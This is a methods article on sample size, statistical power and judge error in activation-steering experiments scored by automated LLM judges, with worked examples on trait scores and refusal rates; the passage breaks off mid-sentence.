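# Sample size and statistical power when language model steering is scored by automated judges

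## What a judged steering experiment measures

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal state while it runs. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers before it picks each next word. Some traits of the output, such as humour or flattery, correspond roughly to directions in the space of those numbers, so adding a vector along one of these directions tends to bring out the trait. Steering needs no retraining. Researchers use it to control models and to test ideas about what the activations represent.

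To tell whether steering worked, someone has to read the model's responses, and there are usually too many for people to read. Many experimenters therefore use a second language model, the judge, to read each response and score it, often from 0 to 100. Several steps in this measurement are random, and the size of the experiment limits how small an effect it can detect. Statisticians have standard methods for working out that limit in advance, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets them out for tests of language models in general. Steering experiments are more complicated because the judge also makes errors.

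### One prompt, two arms

Suppose an experimenter has a vector meant to make a model funnier, and the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. The model answers the prompt once normally and once while the experimenter adds the vector to its activations. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two small open models toward six personas in *Steering at the Source*. They used the common form of the operation, h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the vector and α is the steering strength. The addition happens at every token (a word or piece of a word) of the response. To obtain v, they ran the model on prompts that invite the trait and on neutral prompts, averaged the activations within each group and subtracted one average from the other. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses the unmodified model, where α is zero, as its baseline.

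Each condition, steered or unsteered, is an arm. One sampled response is a generation, and one scoring of it is a judge call. Suppose the judge scores the unsteered answer to a prompt 21 for humour and the steered answer to the same prompt 64. The paired difference for that prompt is 43. Pairing matters because some prompts lead to more humour than others. Answers to a question about funeral arrangements usually contain few jokes in either arm, and subtracting one score from the other removes that low baseline. By Miller's formula for paired differences, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference if the scores in the two arms have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

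Versions of this subtraction appear across the steering literature. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing steering methods, defines a steered output as a counterfactual generation, which is what the model writes for a given prompt when someone intervenes on its activations. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) subtracts the unsteered score from the mean judge score at the strongest setting, then averages over the layers tested. The result can be negative because steering toward a trait sometimes reduces that trait.

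### The target quantity

A difference of 43 on one prompt is of little interest in itself. To say what the experiment is trying to estimate, let the true score of a response be the average that careful human raters would give it. Every prompt then has a true effect, which is the average true score of all the responses the steered model might write for it, minus the same average for the unsteered model. The target quantity is the mean of these true effects over a population of prompts:

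Δ = E[ T_steered(p) − T_unsteered(p) ]

T is the average true score for prompt p in that arm, and E is the average over all prompts in the population. The experimenter has only n prompts and treats them as a random draw from that population. Miller calls it a super-population, an unseen, infinite set of questions that includes the few in the test.

The mean true effect on the n prompts in hand is a different quantity from the population mean. With enough generations and judging, an experimenter could learn the mean for a list of only twenty prompts almost exactly, but the population mean would remain uncertain because another twenty prompts would have a different mean. Sometimes only the listed prompts matter, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. Usually other prompts matter too. In another of Wang's examples,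 one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, both without randomness. For a model that knows half of the material, the draw of questions alone moves the count by about five, so a gap of two is unremarkable.

A claim that a vector makes a model funnier extends to prompts that nobody has tried yet, so the right target is the population mean. Izawa and colleagues evaluated each persona on 20 questions, combined each question with ten system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to get 200 samples, and averaged over five independent runs. Repeating the runs makes the estimate for those 20 questions more precise but gives no information about other questions, so the spread between runs would understate the uncertainty about questions in general.

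### Repeating one step at a time

Repeating one step of the experiment while keeping everything else fixed shows where the uncertainty comes from. The table shows this for the tablecloth prompt, using illustrative numbers and assuming for now that the judge makes no systematic errors.

| Step repeated | Held fixed | Three results | Name of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge call | Prompt, arm, response | Scores of 64, 60 and 65 | Judge noise, σj² |
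| Generation | Prompt, arm | Scores of 63, 48 and 72, each averaged over many judge calls | Generation noise, σg² |
| Prompt | Vector, steering strength | True effects of 38, 5 and −4 | Effect variation across prompts, ω² |

Judge noise is the variance between repeated judge calls on an identical response. It can be zero for most responses and large for a few. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) rescored 312 outputs three times each. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the outputs, but the largest gap between scores for one output was 25 points. Judge noise also depends a good deal on the task. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most self-consistent judge on a set of open-ended conversations gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

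Experimenters often set the judge's temperature, the parameter that controls random word choice, to zero to remove this noise, but some can remain. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) uses temperature zero explicitly to make scoring deterministic. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) points out that a hosted model can still give different answers at this setting because of how the provider batches requests and routes them inside the model. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that zero temperature reduced the inconsistency of two judges without eliminating it. It is safer to score some responses twice and check whether the scores match.

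Generation noise is the variance between responses to the same prompt in the same arm. Miller advises against reducing it by lowering the steered model's temperature. A model at temperature zero behaves differently from the same model at its normal setting, so the experiment would no longer estimate the effect of steering at that normal setting. Lowering the temperature may also just shift variance from within questions to between them. In one of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test, going to temperature zero removes the noise within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

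Effect variation across prompts is the variance of the true effects. It is large when a vector greatly changes the answers to some prompts but not others. It doesn't include differences shared by both arms, such as some prompts getting funnier answers than others, because subtracting one arm's scores from the other's cancels them. Sampling more responses to the same prompts will not reduce it.

These variances are nested, so the effect of repetition depends on what is repeated. Extra judge calls average out only judge noise. An extra generation comes with its own judge call, so it helps average out both generation noise and judge noise, and an extra prompt helps average out all of these variances. Ten responses to each of 20 prompts are therefore not 200 independent observations, and Miller warns against computing a standard error as if they were. Which variance is largest has to be measured.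 Wang compared very many pairs of models and found that the noise from sampling answers was typically larger than the variation between questions, but all of the data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so the result may well be different for steering.

### Noise and bias

Judge bias is a systematic gap between the judge's scores and those careful human raters would give. Scoring the same output repeatedly does not reduce it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges score each student essay several times. One or two calls per essay were enough to make a judge's scores highly reproducible, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports agreement between repeated calls separately from agreement with people.

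A steering experiment can tolerate a good deal of judge bias because it reports the difference between two arms, and bias that is equal in both cancels. If a judge scores every response 10 points too high for humour, true scores of 20 and 60 become 30 and 70, but the difference is still 40.

The cancellation depends on the score being additive, and several common scores are not. On a scale that stops at 100, a judge that scores 10 points too high can add only 5 points to a response that deserves 95. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that a yes-or-no judge that is equally accurate in both arms rescales the effect. *AXBENCH* rates the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2 and combines the ratings by their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. Suppose the last two ratings are 2 in both arms, and the true concept rating is 0 without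 steering and 1 with it. The combined scores are 0 and 1.5. If the judge rates the concept one point too high in both arms, the combined scores become 1.5 and 2, and the difference shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5.

The more serious problem is differential judge error, meaning error that differs between steered and unsteered outputs. Imagine that the humour vector only adds exclamation marks, and that the judge mistakes them for jokes and awards 10 extra points. The vector then appears to raise humour by 10 points when it does nothing of the kind. If b is the average judge bias in an arm, the measured difference settles, as the experiment grows, on

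Δ + (b_steered − b_unsteered)

and the second term is indistinguishable from a steering effect in the judge's scores alone. More prompts make matters worse in one respect, since they give the wrong number a narrower margin of error.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an automated judge and a panel of people rated the same sample of work done with two families of models. The judge's average ratings for the two families were 3.85 and 3.56, while the people's were 3.52 and 3.40. The judge rated both families higher than the people did, but by unequal amounts, so a difference of 0.12 in the human ratings became 0.29 in the judge's.

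*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) directly measured how the choice of scorer affects a reported result. It compared how often models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists after different follow-up prompts. On 300 matched cases, the difference between one assertive prompt and a neutral one was 9.3 percentage points according to an automatic scorer and 2.3 according to a reference rater. The scorer had performed well in a separate check, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, at best 1) of 0.916. In another comparison, the scorer and the rater gave nearly the same difference, at −16.3 and −16.7 points. The reference rater was itself a language model, so the study shows how much the two measurements can differ but not which was closer to human judgement.

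Errors can also cancel by chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compared two models on law questions using two judges, both of which substantially overstated the accuracy of both models. One judge overstated the two accuracies by nearly the same amount, so the comparison came out about right, but the other judge's errors differed enough that the comparison pointed slightly in the wrong direction.

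There are reasons to expect unequal judge errors in steering experiments. Strong steering damages the text. Izawa and colleagues saw coherence fall sharply as they pushed models toward extreme personas, so the steered arm may contain a kind of response that is rare in the unsteered arm. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) explains that a judge's overall error rates can differ between two systems even if it is equally likely to err on either system's output when the task and correct verdict are the same. This happens when one system's successes fall on tasks where success is harder to recognise. A judge's errors can therefore be differential without any special leniency toward steered text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understate that of stronger ones.

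There is little direct evidence on how well judges agree with humans when scoring steered outputs. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared a judge with one human annotator on 50 outputs and found an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, of about 0.70. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared a judge with ratings by its authors, who scored 1,200 continuations without knowing their origin. The judge gave the top score of 2 for following the instruction in 176 cases where the human rater had given 1. Agreement pooled over all outputs doesn't show whether such errors affect both arms of an experiment equally. Checking this requires human labels in each arm, which can also be used to correct the estimate.

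### Power and the minimum detectable effect

The remaining terms describe how well an experiment can tell an effect from noise. They can be defined with a hypothetical experiment in which 25 prompts produce paired differences with a standard deviation of 20 points.

The standard error is the typical distance between an experiment's average and the average it would have with unlimited data. Here it is 20 divided by the square root of 25, or 4 points. The significance level is the probability of concluding that there is an effect when there is none. By convention it is 5%. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, this means concluding that there is an effect only when the average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors, or 7.8 points, from zero in either direction.

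If the true difference is 5 points, the averages of repeated experiments will scatter around 5, and only about 24% of them will pass the threshold. That 24% is the power, the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size when it exists. The minimum detectable effect, δ, is the smallest true difference that the design detects with a chosen power, commonly 80%. For 80% of experiments to pass 7.8, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above 7.8, so δ is about 11.2 points. With 100 prompts, the standard error falls to 2 points, the power to detect a 5-point difference rises to about 71%, and δ falls to 5.6 points. Calculating the number of prompts needed for a chosen δ requires estimates of the three variances.

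Some researchers report a standardised effect size, which is the difference divided by a standard deviation. In the example this is 5 divided by 20, or 0.25. It allows rough comparison between scales, but it depends on which standard deviation is used. If the experimenter averages several generations per prompt, the paired differences vary less and the standardised effect grows, even though the steering is no stronger and the expected difference in points is unchanged.

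A non-significant result in an experiment with 25 prompts is weak evidence about whether steering works. If the average difference is 3 points, the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) runs from −4.8 to 10.8, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with an effect of 10 points. The probability of a non-significant result is 95% if the vector does nothing and 76% if the true effect is 5 points, so observing one should barely change anyone's opinion about which is true. With 100 prompts, the probability given a 5-point effect drops to 29%, and a non-significant result starts to count as evidence against an effect of that size.

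In the small experiment, a positive average has to exceed 7.8 points to be statistically significant, so whenever the experiment correctly detects the 5-point effect, it overstates that effect by more than half.

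## One steering vector scored from 0 to 100

The simplest judged steering experiment tests one vector, at one steering strength, for its effect on one trait. Izawa and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge to rate each trait from 0 (absent) to 100 (strongly present). Anyone planning such an experiment has to choose how many prompts to use, how many responses to sample for each prompt, and how many times the judge should score each response. A single formula relates these choices to the smallest effect the experiment can reliably detect.

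### Deriving the number of prompts

Let n be the number of prompts, K the number of generations per prompt in each arm, and J the number of judge calls per generation. Averaging the J scores of one response reduces the variance from judge noise to σj²/J. Generation noise adds σg², so a response's average score has variance σg² + σj²/J around the mean for that prompt and arm. Averaging over K responses divides this variance by K.

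The errors in the two arms are independent, so their variances add in the paired difference, which produces a factor of 2. With effect variation included, the variance of a paired difference is

V = ω² + 2(σg² + σj²/J)/K

and the standard error of the average difference over n prompts is √(V/n). The minimum detectable effect δ is (z_{α/2} + z_β) standard errors. At 5% significance and 80% power, the two z values are again 1.96 and 0.84. (The α in this subscript is the significance level, not the steering strength, and β is the probability of missing the effect.) Solving for n gives

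n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² [ω² + 2(σg² + σj²/J)/K] / δ²

This is Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions, with judge noise as a separate term. Miller's version has one noise term per model, which covers anything that makes repeated scores on a question differ.

The formula assumes that scores have the same variance in both arms. If scores vary more for steered responses than for unsteered ones, the sum of the two variances should replace twice the common variance. The formula also assumes that judge calls are independent. If the provider stores the judge's first answer and returns it again, five calls give no more information than one.

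Pairing scores by prompt removes much of the variance here. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studied how well a judge picks the best of several responses to a prompt, and attributes 74% of the variance in the judge's scores to differences between prompts. Paired differences cancel the part of that variance that the two arms share.

### A worked case

Suppose that ω = 12, σg = 15, σj = 8 and δ = 5, all in points on the judge's scale. These values are illustrative assumptions. With one generation per arm and one judge call per generation, V = 144 + 2 × (225 + 64) = 722, and the experiment needs 227 prompts.

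| Generations per prompt and arm (K) | Judge calls per generation (J) | Prompts | Total generations | Total judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 227 | 454 | 454 |
| 1 | 5 | 195 | 390 | 1,950 |
| 5 | 1 | 82 | 820 | 820 |
| 5 | 5 | 76 | 760 | 3,800 |

Scoring each response five times saves only 32 prompts and more than quadruples the number of judge calls. Judge noise contributes 128 of the 722, so even with unlimited scoring of each response, the study would need 187 prompts. Sampling five responses per prompt saves far more prompts but nearly doubles the number of generations. Resampling can't reduce the effect variation of 144, so the study would still need at least 46 prompts however many responses were sampled.

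When new prompts are easy to obtain, adding them makes smaller differences detectable than repeating the same prompts does. With about 450 generations in total, 227 prompts answered once in each arm are enough to detect a difference of 5 points. With 45 prompts answered five times in each arm, the smallest detectable difference is 6.7 points. *CyclicJudge* (2026) similarly concludes that, when scoring a single model, using as many distinct scenarios as possible always reduces the total variance.

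Repeats are more useful when the list of prompts is fixed. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points, but requires 3,960 answers across the two models. By the same formula, if enough questions existed, asking each model about 610 questions once would give the same minimum detectable effect with about 1,220 answers.

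An experiment with 20 questions per persona, like the study by Izawa and colleagues, can't reliably detect an effect smaller than about 7.5 points under the illustrative assumptions, however many responses the experimenter samples. Twenty questions are enough to detect large effects. In that study, steering a few attention heads (components of a layer) for humour in one model gave an average trait score of 60.7 at acceptable coherence, while steering the layer's whole attention output gave 28.9. For hallucination, the scores were 69.0 and 61.7, and a gap of 7.3 points would be close to the limit.

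The required number of prompts depends heavily on δ. Halving δ from 5 points to 2.5 raises the number from 227 to 907, and doubling it to 10 lowers the number to 57. For experiments with few prompts, using a t-test instead of the normal approximation adds about two prompts. The experimenter should choose δ based on what difference would matter to a reader, which the usual checks of a judge don't measure. When Izawa and colleagues compared their judge with three people, they used pairs of responses in which one scored above 80 for the trait and the other between 10 and 30. The people agreed with the judge 92.8% of the time, which is good evidence that people can see gaps of 50 points but provides little information about gaps of 5.

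### When prompts, generations and judge calls differ in cost

Prompts aren't always cheap. Someone may have to write them, check that they suit the trait, and keep them separate from the prompts that produced the vector. Let c_p be the cost of a prompt, c_g the cost of a generation and c_j the cost of a judge call. Each prompt needs 2K generations and 2KJ judge calls, so the experiment costs n[c_p + 2K(c_g + J·c_j)]. Since n is proportional to V, the cheapest design for a given δ minimises

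[ω² + 2(σg² + σj²/J)/K] × [c_p + 2K(c_g + J·c_j)]

Holding J fixed and setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives

K² = c_p(σg² + σj²/J) / [ω²(c_g + J·c_j)]

With K at this value, the cost depends on J only through the product (σg² + σj²/J)(c_g + J·c_j). Minimising that product gives the best J, and putting it back into the expression for K simplifies both:

J = (σj/σg) √(c_g/c_j)

K = (σg/ω) √(c_p/c_g)

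Judging each response more than once is therefore worthwhile when the judge is noisy compared with the variation between responses and judge calls are cheap compared with generations. Generating more than one response per prompt is worthwhile when responses vary a lot compared with the true effects and prompts are expensive. J and K must be whole numbers of at least 1. If the formula for J gives less than 1, the experimenter should set J to 1 and use the earlier expression for K.

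In the worked case, a second judge call per response is worthwhile only if a generation costs more than seven times as much as a judge call. That is unlikely when the steered model is small and the judge is a larger commercial one. With one judge call per response, a second generation per prompt is worthwhile once a prompt costs about as much as a generation and its judge call combined. Five generations are best when a prompt costs roughly 10 to 15 times that combined amount.

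The next table shows the total cost if a scored generation costs one cent, again as an illustration.

| Generations per prompt and arm (K) | Prompts | Cost if a prompt costs 0.1 cents | Cost if a prompt costs 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227 | $4.77 | $61.29 |
| 2 | 136 | $5.58 | $39.44 |
| 5 | 82 | $8.28 | $28.70 |
| 10 | 64 | $12.86 | $28.80 |
| 20 | 55 | $22.06 | $35.75 |

With 25-cent prompts the formula recommends seven generations, but anything from five to ten costs nearly the same, so rough estimates of the variances are enough to choose K. The cheap prompts in the third column must still differ from one another. A language model can write hundreds of prompts for almost nothing, but if many are paraphrases, they count as fewer independent prompts, as do prompts grouped by concept.

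The two arms needn't have the same number of generations either. Miller's formula allows a different number for each model, and for a fixed total the best split is proportional to the standard deviations. Suppose scored responses have a standard deviation of 24 points in the steered arm and 6 in the unsteered arm, and the budget allows ten generations per prompt. Five in each arm would require 84 prompts, but eight steered and two unsteered would require 74.

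### Estimating the variances from a pilot

The formula needs accurate estimates of the variances, which depend on the model, the trait, the steering strength and the judge. A pilot can estimate all three variances if it repeats both generations and judge calls. Suppose an experimenter draws 20 prompts at random from the intended population, samples three responses per prompt in each arm, and has the judge score every response twice. This takes 120 generations and 240 judge calls.

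To estimate the judge variance σj², the experimenter computes the variance between the two scores of each response and averages it over all responses. Next, the experimenter averages the two scores of each response and computes the variance between responses to the same prompt in the same arm. This estimates σg² + σj²/2, so subtracting half of the judge variance leaves σg². Finally, the variance of the 20 paired differences estimates ω² + 2(σg² + σj²/2)/3, and subtracting the second term leaves ω².

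If the pilot matched the worked case exactly, the three computed variances would be 64, 257 and about 315. Subtracting 32 from 257 gives a σg² of 225, and subtracting about 171 from 315 gives an ω² of 144.

The last subtraction is easy to forget, and omitting it would more than double the estimate of ω² here. Wang tested a similar correction on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, using five answers per question. Without the correction, the estimated variation between questions had a typical error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. More questions don't help because the leftover noise biases the estimate for every question in the same direction. The correction can also produce a negative estimate of ω² by chance. A negative estimate means that the pilot was too small to measure how much the effect varies, and it isn't evidence that the effect doesn't vary.

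The σg² from a pilot also includes some judge error. If a judge misreads a particular joke the same way every time, repeated calls will agree, so the error will add to the variance between responses and not to σj². This is convenient for planning because sampling new responses averages out these errors, as long as they are equally common in both arms.

A pilot with 20 prompts gives only a rough estimate of the total variance. For normally distributed differences, the 95% confidence interval for the variance runs from about 0.58 to 2.13 times the estimate. If the required sample size calculated from the pilot is 227 prompts, the corresponding interval for the true requirement is 132 to 484. If the true requirement is 484 and the experimenter uses 227, the power is about 48% instead of 80%. The interval would be less reliable if steering effects are skewed, as they may be, with little change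 on most prompts and a large change on a few.

The uncertainty about ω alone is even greater. In the pilot above, even if the noise part were known exactly, the interval for ω would run from about 3 to 22 points. A larger pilot narrows the intervals only slowly. With 50 prompts, the interval for the total variance runs from 0.70 to 1.55 times the estimate, and with 100 prompts, from 0.77 to 1.35 times.

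One reasonable response is to plan for a variance above the estimate. Using the upper limit of a one-sided 80% confidence interval would raise the number of prompts from 227 to about 315. The experimenter shouldn't set δ equal to the average difference in the pilot, because that average has a standard error of about 4 points in this example, so a true effect of 5 could easily appear as 1 or 9.

### How repeatable judges are

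Published measurements of repeatability could replace part of the pilot, but few report σj directly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* has two small local models score each response from 0 to 100 three times and reports how often all three scores are identical. This percentage can't be used in the formula because it counts a 1-point disagreement the same as a 30-point one.

In the rescoring experiment in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, the gap between the highest and lowest of three scores for the same output had a median of zero and a mean of 2.58 points. Most outputs had no gap, and the average among the rest was about 8 points. Perfect agreement after rescoring a handful of responses is therefore weak evidence that judge noise is negligible. The noise was also large enough to affect close comparisons. Each of 39 tables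 had eight successive versions, and the same versions scored highest in all three rounds for only 16 tables.

Yagubyan found that 55.3% of the variance in judge scores was between questions and 44.7% was within questions. These shares depend on how much the questions differ from each other, so they don't give a value of σj for another experiment. They do show that judge noise can be a large part of the variance of a single score.

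*Rating Roulette* measures repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The most consistent judge came close to 0.8 on one summarisation test but reached only 0.563 on open-ended conversations. On another summarisation test, two judges were consistent when rating coherence but inconsistent when rating fluency. Experimenters should therefore measure judge noise for humour even if they have already measured it for coherence.

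Judge noise matters more when the difference under study is small. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had one judge score 200 cases per task ten times each. The resulting 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were narrow compared with the full range across models, but about as wide as the typical gap between models adjacent in the ranking.

All of these figures describe repeated scoring by one judge model. Disagreement between judge models is a separate source of variance, and according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), more calls to the same model don't reduce it.

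Izawa and colleagues avoided most of the judge noise without making repeated calls. Their judge answered with a single number, and a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before one is drawn. They took the 20 most likely tokens, kept those that were whole numbers from 0 to 100, and averaged them, weighted by probability. Suppose the judge would answer 70 on 55% of calls and 50 on the rest. One ordinary call returns 70 or 50, but the weighted average is 61, which the mean of many calls would approach. In the worked case, this would lower the requirement from 227 prompts to about 187 without extra judge calls. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities, and it doesn't work in this simple form if the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a score, because the score then depends on which reasoning it happened to write.

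### Whether generation noise dominates in steering

The value of repeated generations depends on how generation noise compares with effect variation. Wang's measurements are the most extensive evidence on the equivalent question for benchmarks. In paired comparisons of different models on MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling answers. For two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on a set of software problems, the ratio was only about one sixth. In the worked case, it is almost exactly one half.

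Wang suggests that the variation between questions is small because current models learn from similar data by similar methods, so the same questions tend to be hard for all of them. The steered and unsteered models are more alike than any pair in that study because they have identical weights. At a steering strength of zero they are the same model, so ω is zero and all of the variance in the paired differences is noise. With very weak steering, most of the variance should therefore be generation noise, and repeating a prompt should be nearly as good as adding a new one.

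Stronger steering is different because the vector may act on some prompts and not on others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each question, Braun measured how much steering changed the gap between the model's internal scores for the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that doesn't. This measure involves no sampled text and no judge, so differences between prompts reflect only variation in the steering effect. Braun calls a prompt anti-steerable if steering moves the gap in the wrong direction.

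Tan and colleagues, whose 2024 study Braun builds on, found that a substantial share of prompts were anti-steerable. How well steering worked depended mainly on the behaviour, and the patterns were similar in two models. This suggests that an experimenter needs a separate estimate of ω for each trait. The results don't give a value of ω for judged text, because part of the variation came from the models' bias towards particular answer tokens, such as A over B, which has no direct counterpart in free writing.

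The share of prompts that steering moves the wrong way is a useful check on an assumed ω. The table gives this share for an average effect of 5 points, assuming true effects are normally distributed and keeping the other illustrative values.

| Effect variation (ω) | Prompts with a negative true effect | Prompts needed, K = 1 | Prompts needed, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 187 | 42 |
| 12 | 34% | 227 | 82 |
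| 25 | 42% | 378 | 233 |

When ω is 4, using five generations per prompt cuts the number of prompts needed by more than three quarters and raises the total number of generations only from 374 to 420. When ω is 25, the same change raises the total from 756 to 2,330. Wang's data include no steering and Braun's include no sampled text, so neither shows which value of ω is realistic. An experimenter without a pilot should lean toward more prompts, since that choice is never far from the best one when prompts are easy to obtain, whereas relying on repeats can waste many generations.

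*CyclicJudge* found that generation variance falls as models become more capable, which would make repeats less useful when the steered model is stronger. Generation variance was also low on a test where each generation was a full ten-turn therapy session, because random differences between replies averaged out over the session.

### Why a lower temperature is no free remedy

Lowering the steered model's temperature may not replace repeated generations because, as Miller warns, it may only move generation noise into the variation between prompts. Wang observed this shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from sampling answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

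If a temperature of zero had this effect in the worked case, the 450 points of variance from generation noise would move into ω², raising it from 144 to 594. With one generation and one judge call, the experiment would still need 227 prompts. Five generations per prompt reduce the requirement to 82 prompts at the normal temperature, but they would not help at temperature zero because the five responses would be identical.

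A lower temperature can also shift the average score. In another of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions, so its average score is two thirds. At temperature zero the model always gives its most likely answer, so the average rises to three quarters.

Lowering the judge's temperature is more defensible because the judge is a measuring instrument, and its normal behaviour is not the subject of the experiment. Sunkavalli compared essay scores at temperatures of 0.7 and 0 for eleven judges. The higher temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated calls, while each judge's average score moved by no more than 9 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. However, lowering the temperature may hide some of the error instead of removing it. The judge that would answer 70 on 55% of calls and 50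 on the rest, an average of 61, will answer 70 every time at temperature zero. Its repeated scores will agree perfectly but will all be 9 points above that average.

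## Refusal rates from a yes-or-no judge

In many steering experiments, the experimenter steers a model toward or away from refusing, sends it harmful requests, and has a judge label each response as compliance or refusal. The measured effect is the difference in compliance rate between the two arms. Judge errors are harder to average out here than on a 100-point scale, where a judge can score a funny answer too high on one call and too low on the next, because mislabeling a refusal can only raise the compliance rate.

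Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests without steering, and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 20%. These rates, and the judge error rates used with them, are illustrative assumptions.

### Comparing two compliance rates

A yes-or-no label that comes out positive with probability r has variance r(1 − r), so the assumed rates supply the variances and the experimenter doesn't need a pilot to estimate them. If each arm has n generations, all from different prompts, the required number is

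n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² [r_unsteered(1 − r_unsteered) + r_steered(1 − r_steered)] / (r_steered − r_unsteered)²

At 5% significance and 80% power, detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 20% takes 197 generations per arm. Detecting a rise from 45% to 55% takes 389, because the variance is largest near 50%.

This formula treats the two arms as unrelated. If both arms answer the same prompts, the required number depends on how many prompts change label. Let s₊ be the share of prompts that switch from refusal to compliance under steering, and s₋ the share that switch from compliance to refusal. The difference between the compliance rates is s₊ − s₋, and the paired version of the formula is

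n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² [s₊ + s₋ − (s₊ − s₋)²] / (s₊ − s₋)²

If steering turns 10% of prompts from refusal to compliance and none the other way, 71 prompts are enough. If a prompt's label in one arm is independent of its label in the other, 18% switch to compliance and 8% switch to refusal, and the experiment again needs 197 prompts. Most experiments should fall between these two cases, since models refuse some requests more readily than others. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired labels, needs slightly more prompts, 77 and 202 respectively. A pilot is useful here for estimating how many prompts switch in each direction, which the two compliance rates don't determine.

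### What judge errors cost

Sensitivity is the share of truly compliant responses that the judge labels as compliance, and specificity is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusal. If the true compliance rate is r, the judged rate will on average be

r′ = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms, subtracting one judged rate from the other gives

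r′_steered − r′_unsteered = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (r_steered − r_unsteered)

The factor in front is Youden's index, Y, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, Y is 0.85. The true rates of 10% and 20% become judged rates of 13.5% and 22%, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.5. The experiment then needs 314 generations per arm instead of 197. The shrinkage alone would raise the requirement to 272. The rest of the increase comes from false positives, which push both rates closer to 50% and so increase the variance.

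When compliance is rare, false positives increase the required sample size more than misses do, because there are many more refusals than compliant responses to mislabel. Raising the specificity to 1 would cut the sample size from 314 to 223, whereas raising the sensitivity to 1 would cut it only to 267.

Judge errors also remove much of the benefit of pairing. The figures in the next table hold if the judge's errors on the two responses to a prompt are independent.

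| Switch to compliance | Switch to refusal | Prompts needed, perfect judge | Prompts needed, imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 71 | 188 |
| 14% | 4% | 134 | 251 |
| 18% | 8% | 197 | 314 |

The judge's errors add 117 prompts to the required sample in every row, so the proportional increase is largest where pairing would have saved the most prompts. In the first row, 10% of prompts truly change label, but the judge's labels change on 18%, including nearly 5% in the wrong direction.

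### When the judge errs more often on steered text

Now suppose that steering has no effect on compliance, which is 10% in both arms, but that the judge's specificity falls to 0.90 on steered text. This could happen if the steered model still refuses but then discusses the subject at length, and the judge misclassifies some of these responses as compliance. The judged rates are 13.5% without steering and 18% with it, a false difference of 4.5 points.

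With about 1,025 generations per arm, this difference would be statistically significant 80% of the time. With 314 per arm, the number planned to detect the real effect, the probability is about 34%, above the intended 5%.

If steering has no true effect, the false difference between arms is r times the change in sensitivity minus (1 − r) times the change in specificity, where r is the true compliance rate. At a compliance rate of 10%, each percentage point of specificity lost in the steered arm adds 0.9 points to the difference, while each point of sensitivity lost removes only 0.1. Checks of the judge should therefore focus on refusals that it might mistake for compliance.

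### Correcting the rates with human labels

An experimenter who knows the judge's error rates can undo their effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the equation for the judged rate:

r = (r′ + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

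A judged rate of 22% gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 20%, which is the true rate. In practice, people have to label a sample of responses that the judge has also labelled, known as a calibration set, to provide estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Those estimates are uncertain, so the variance of a corrected rate has three parts:

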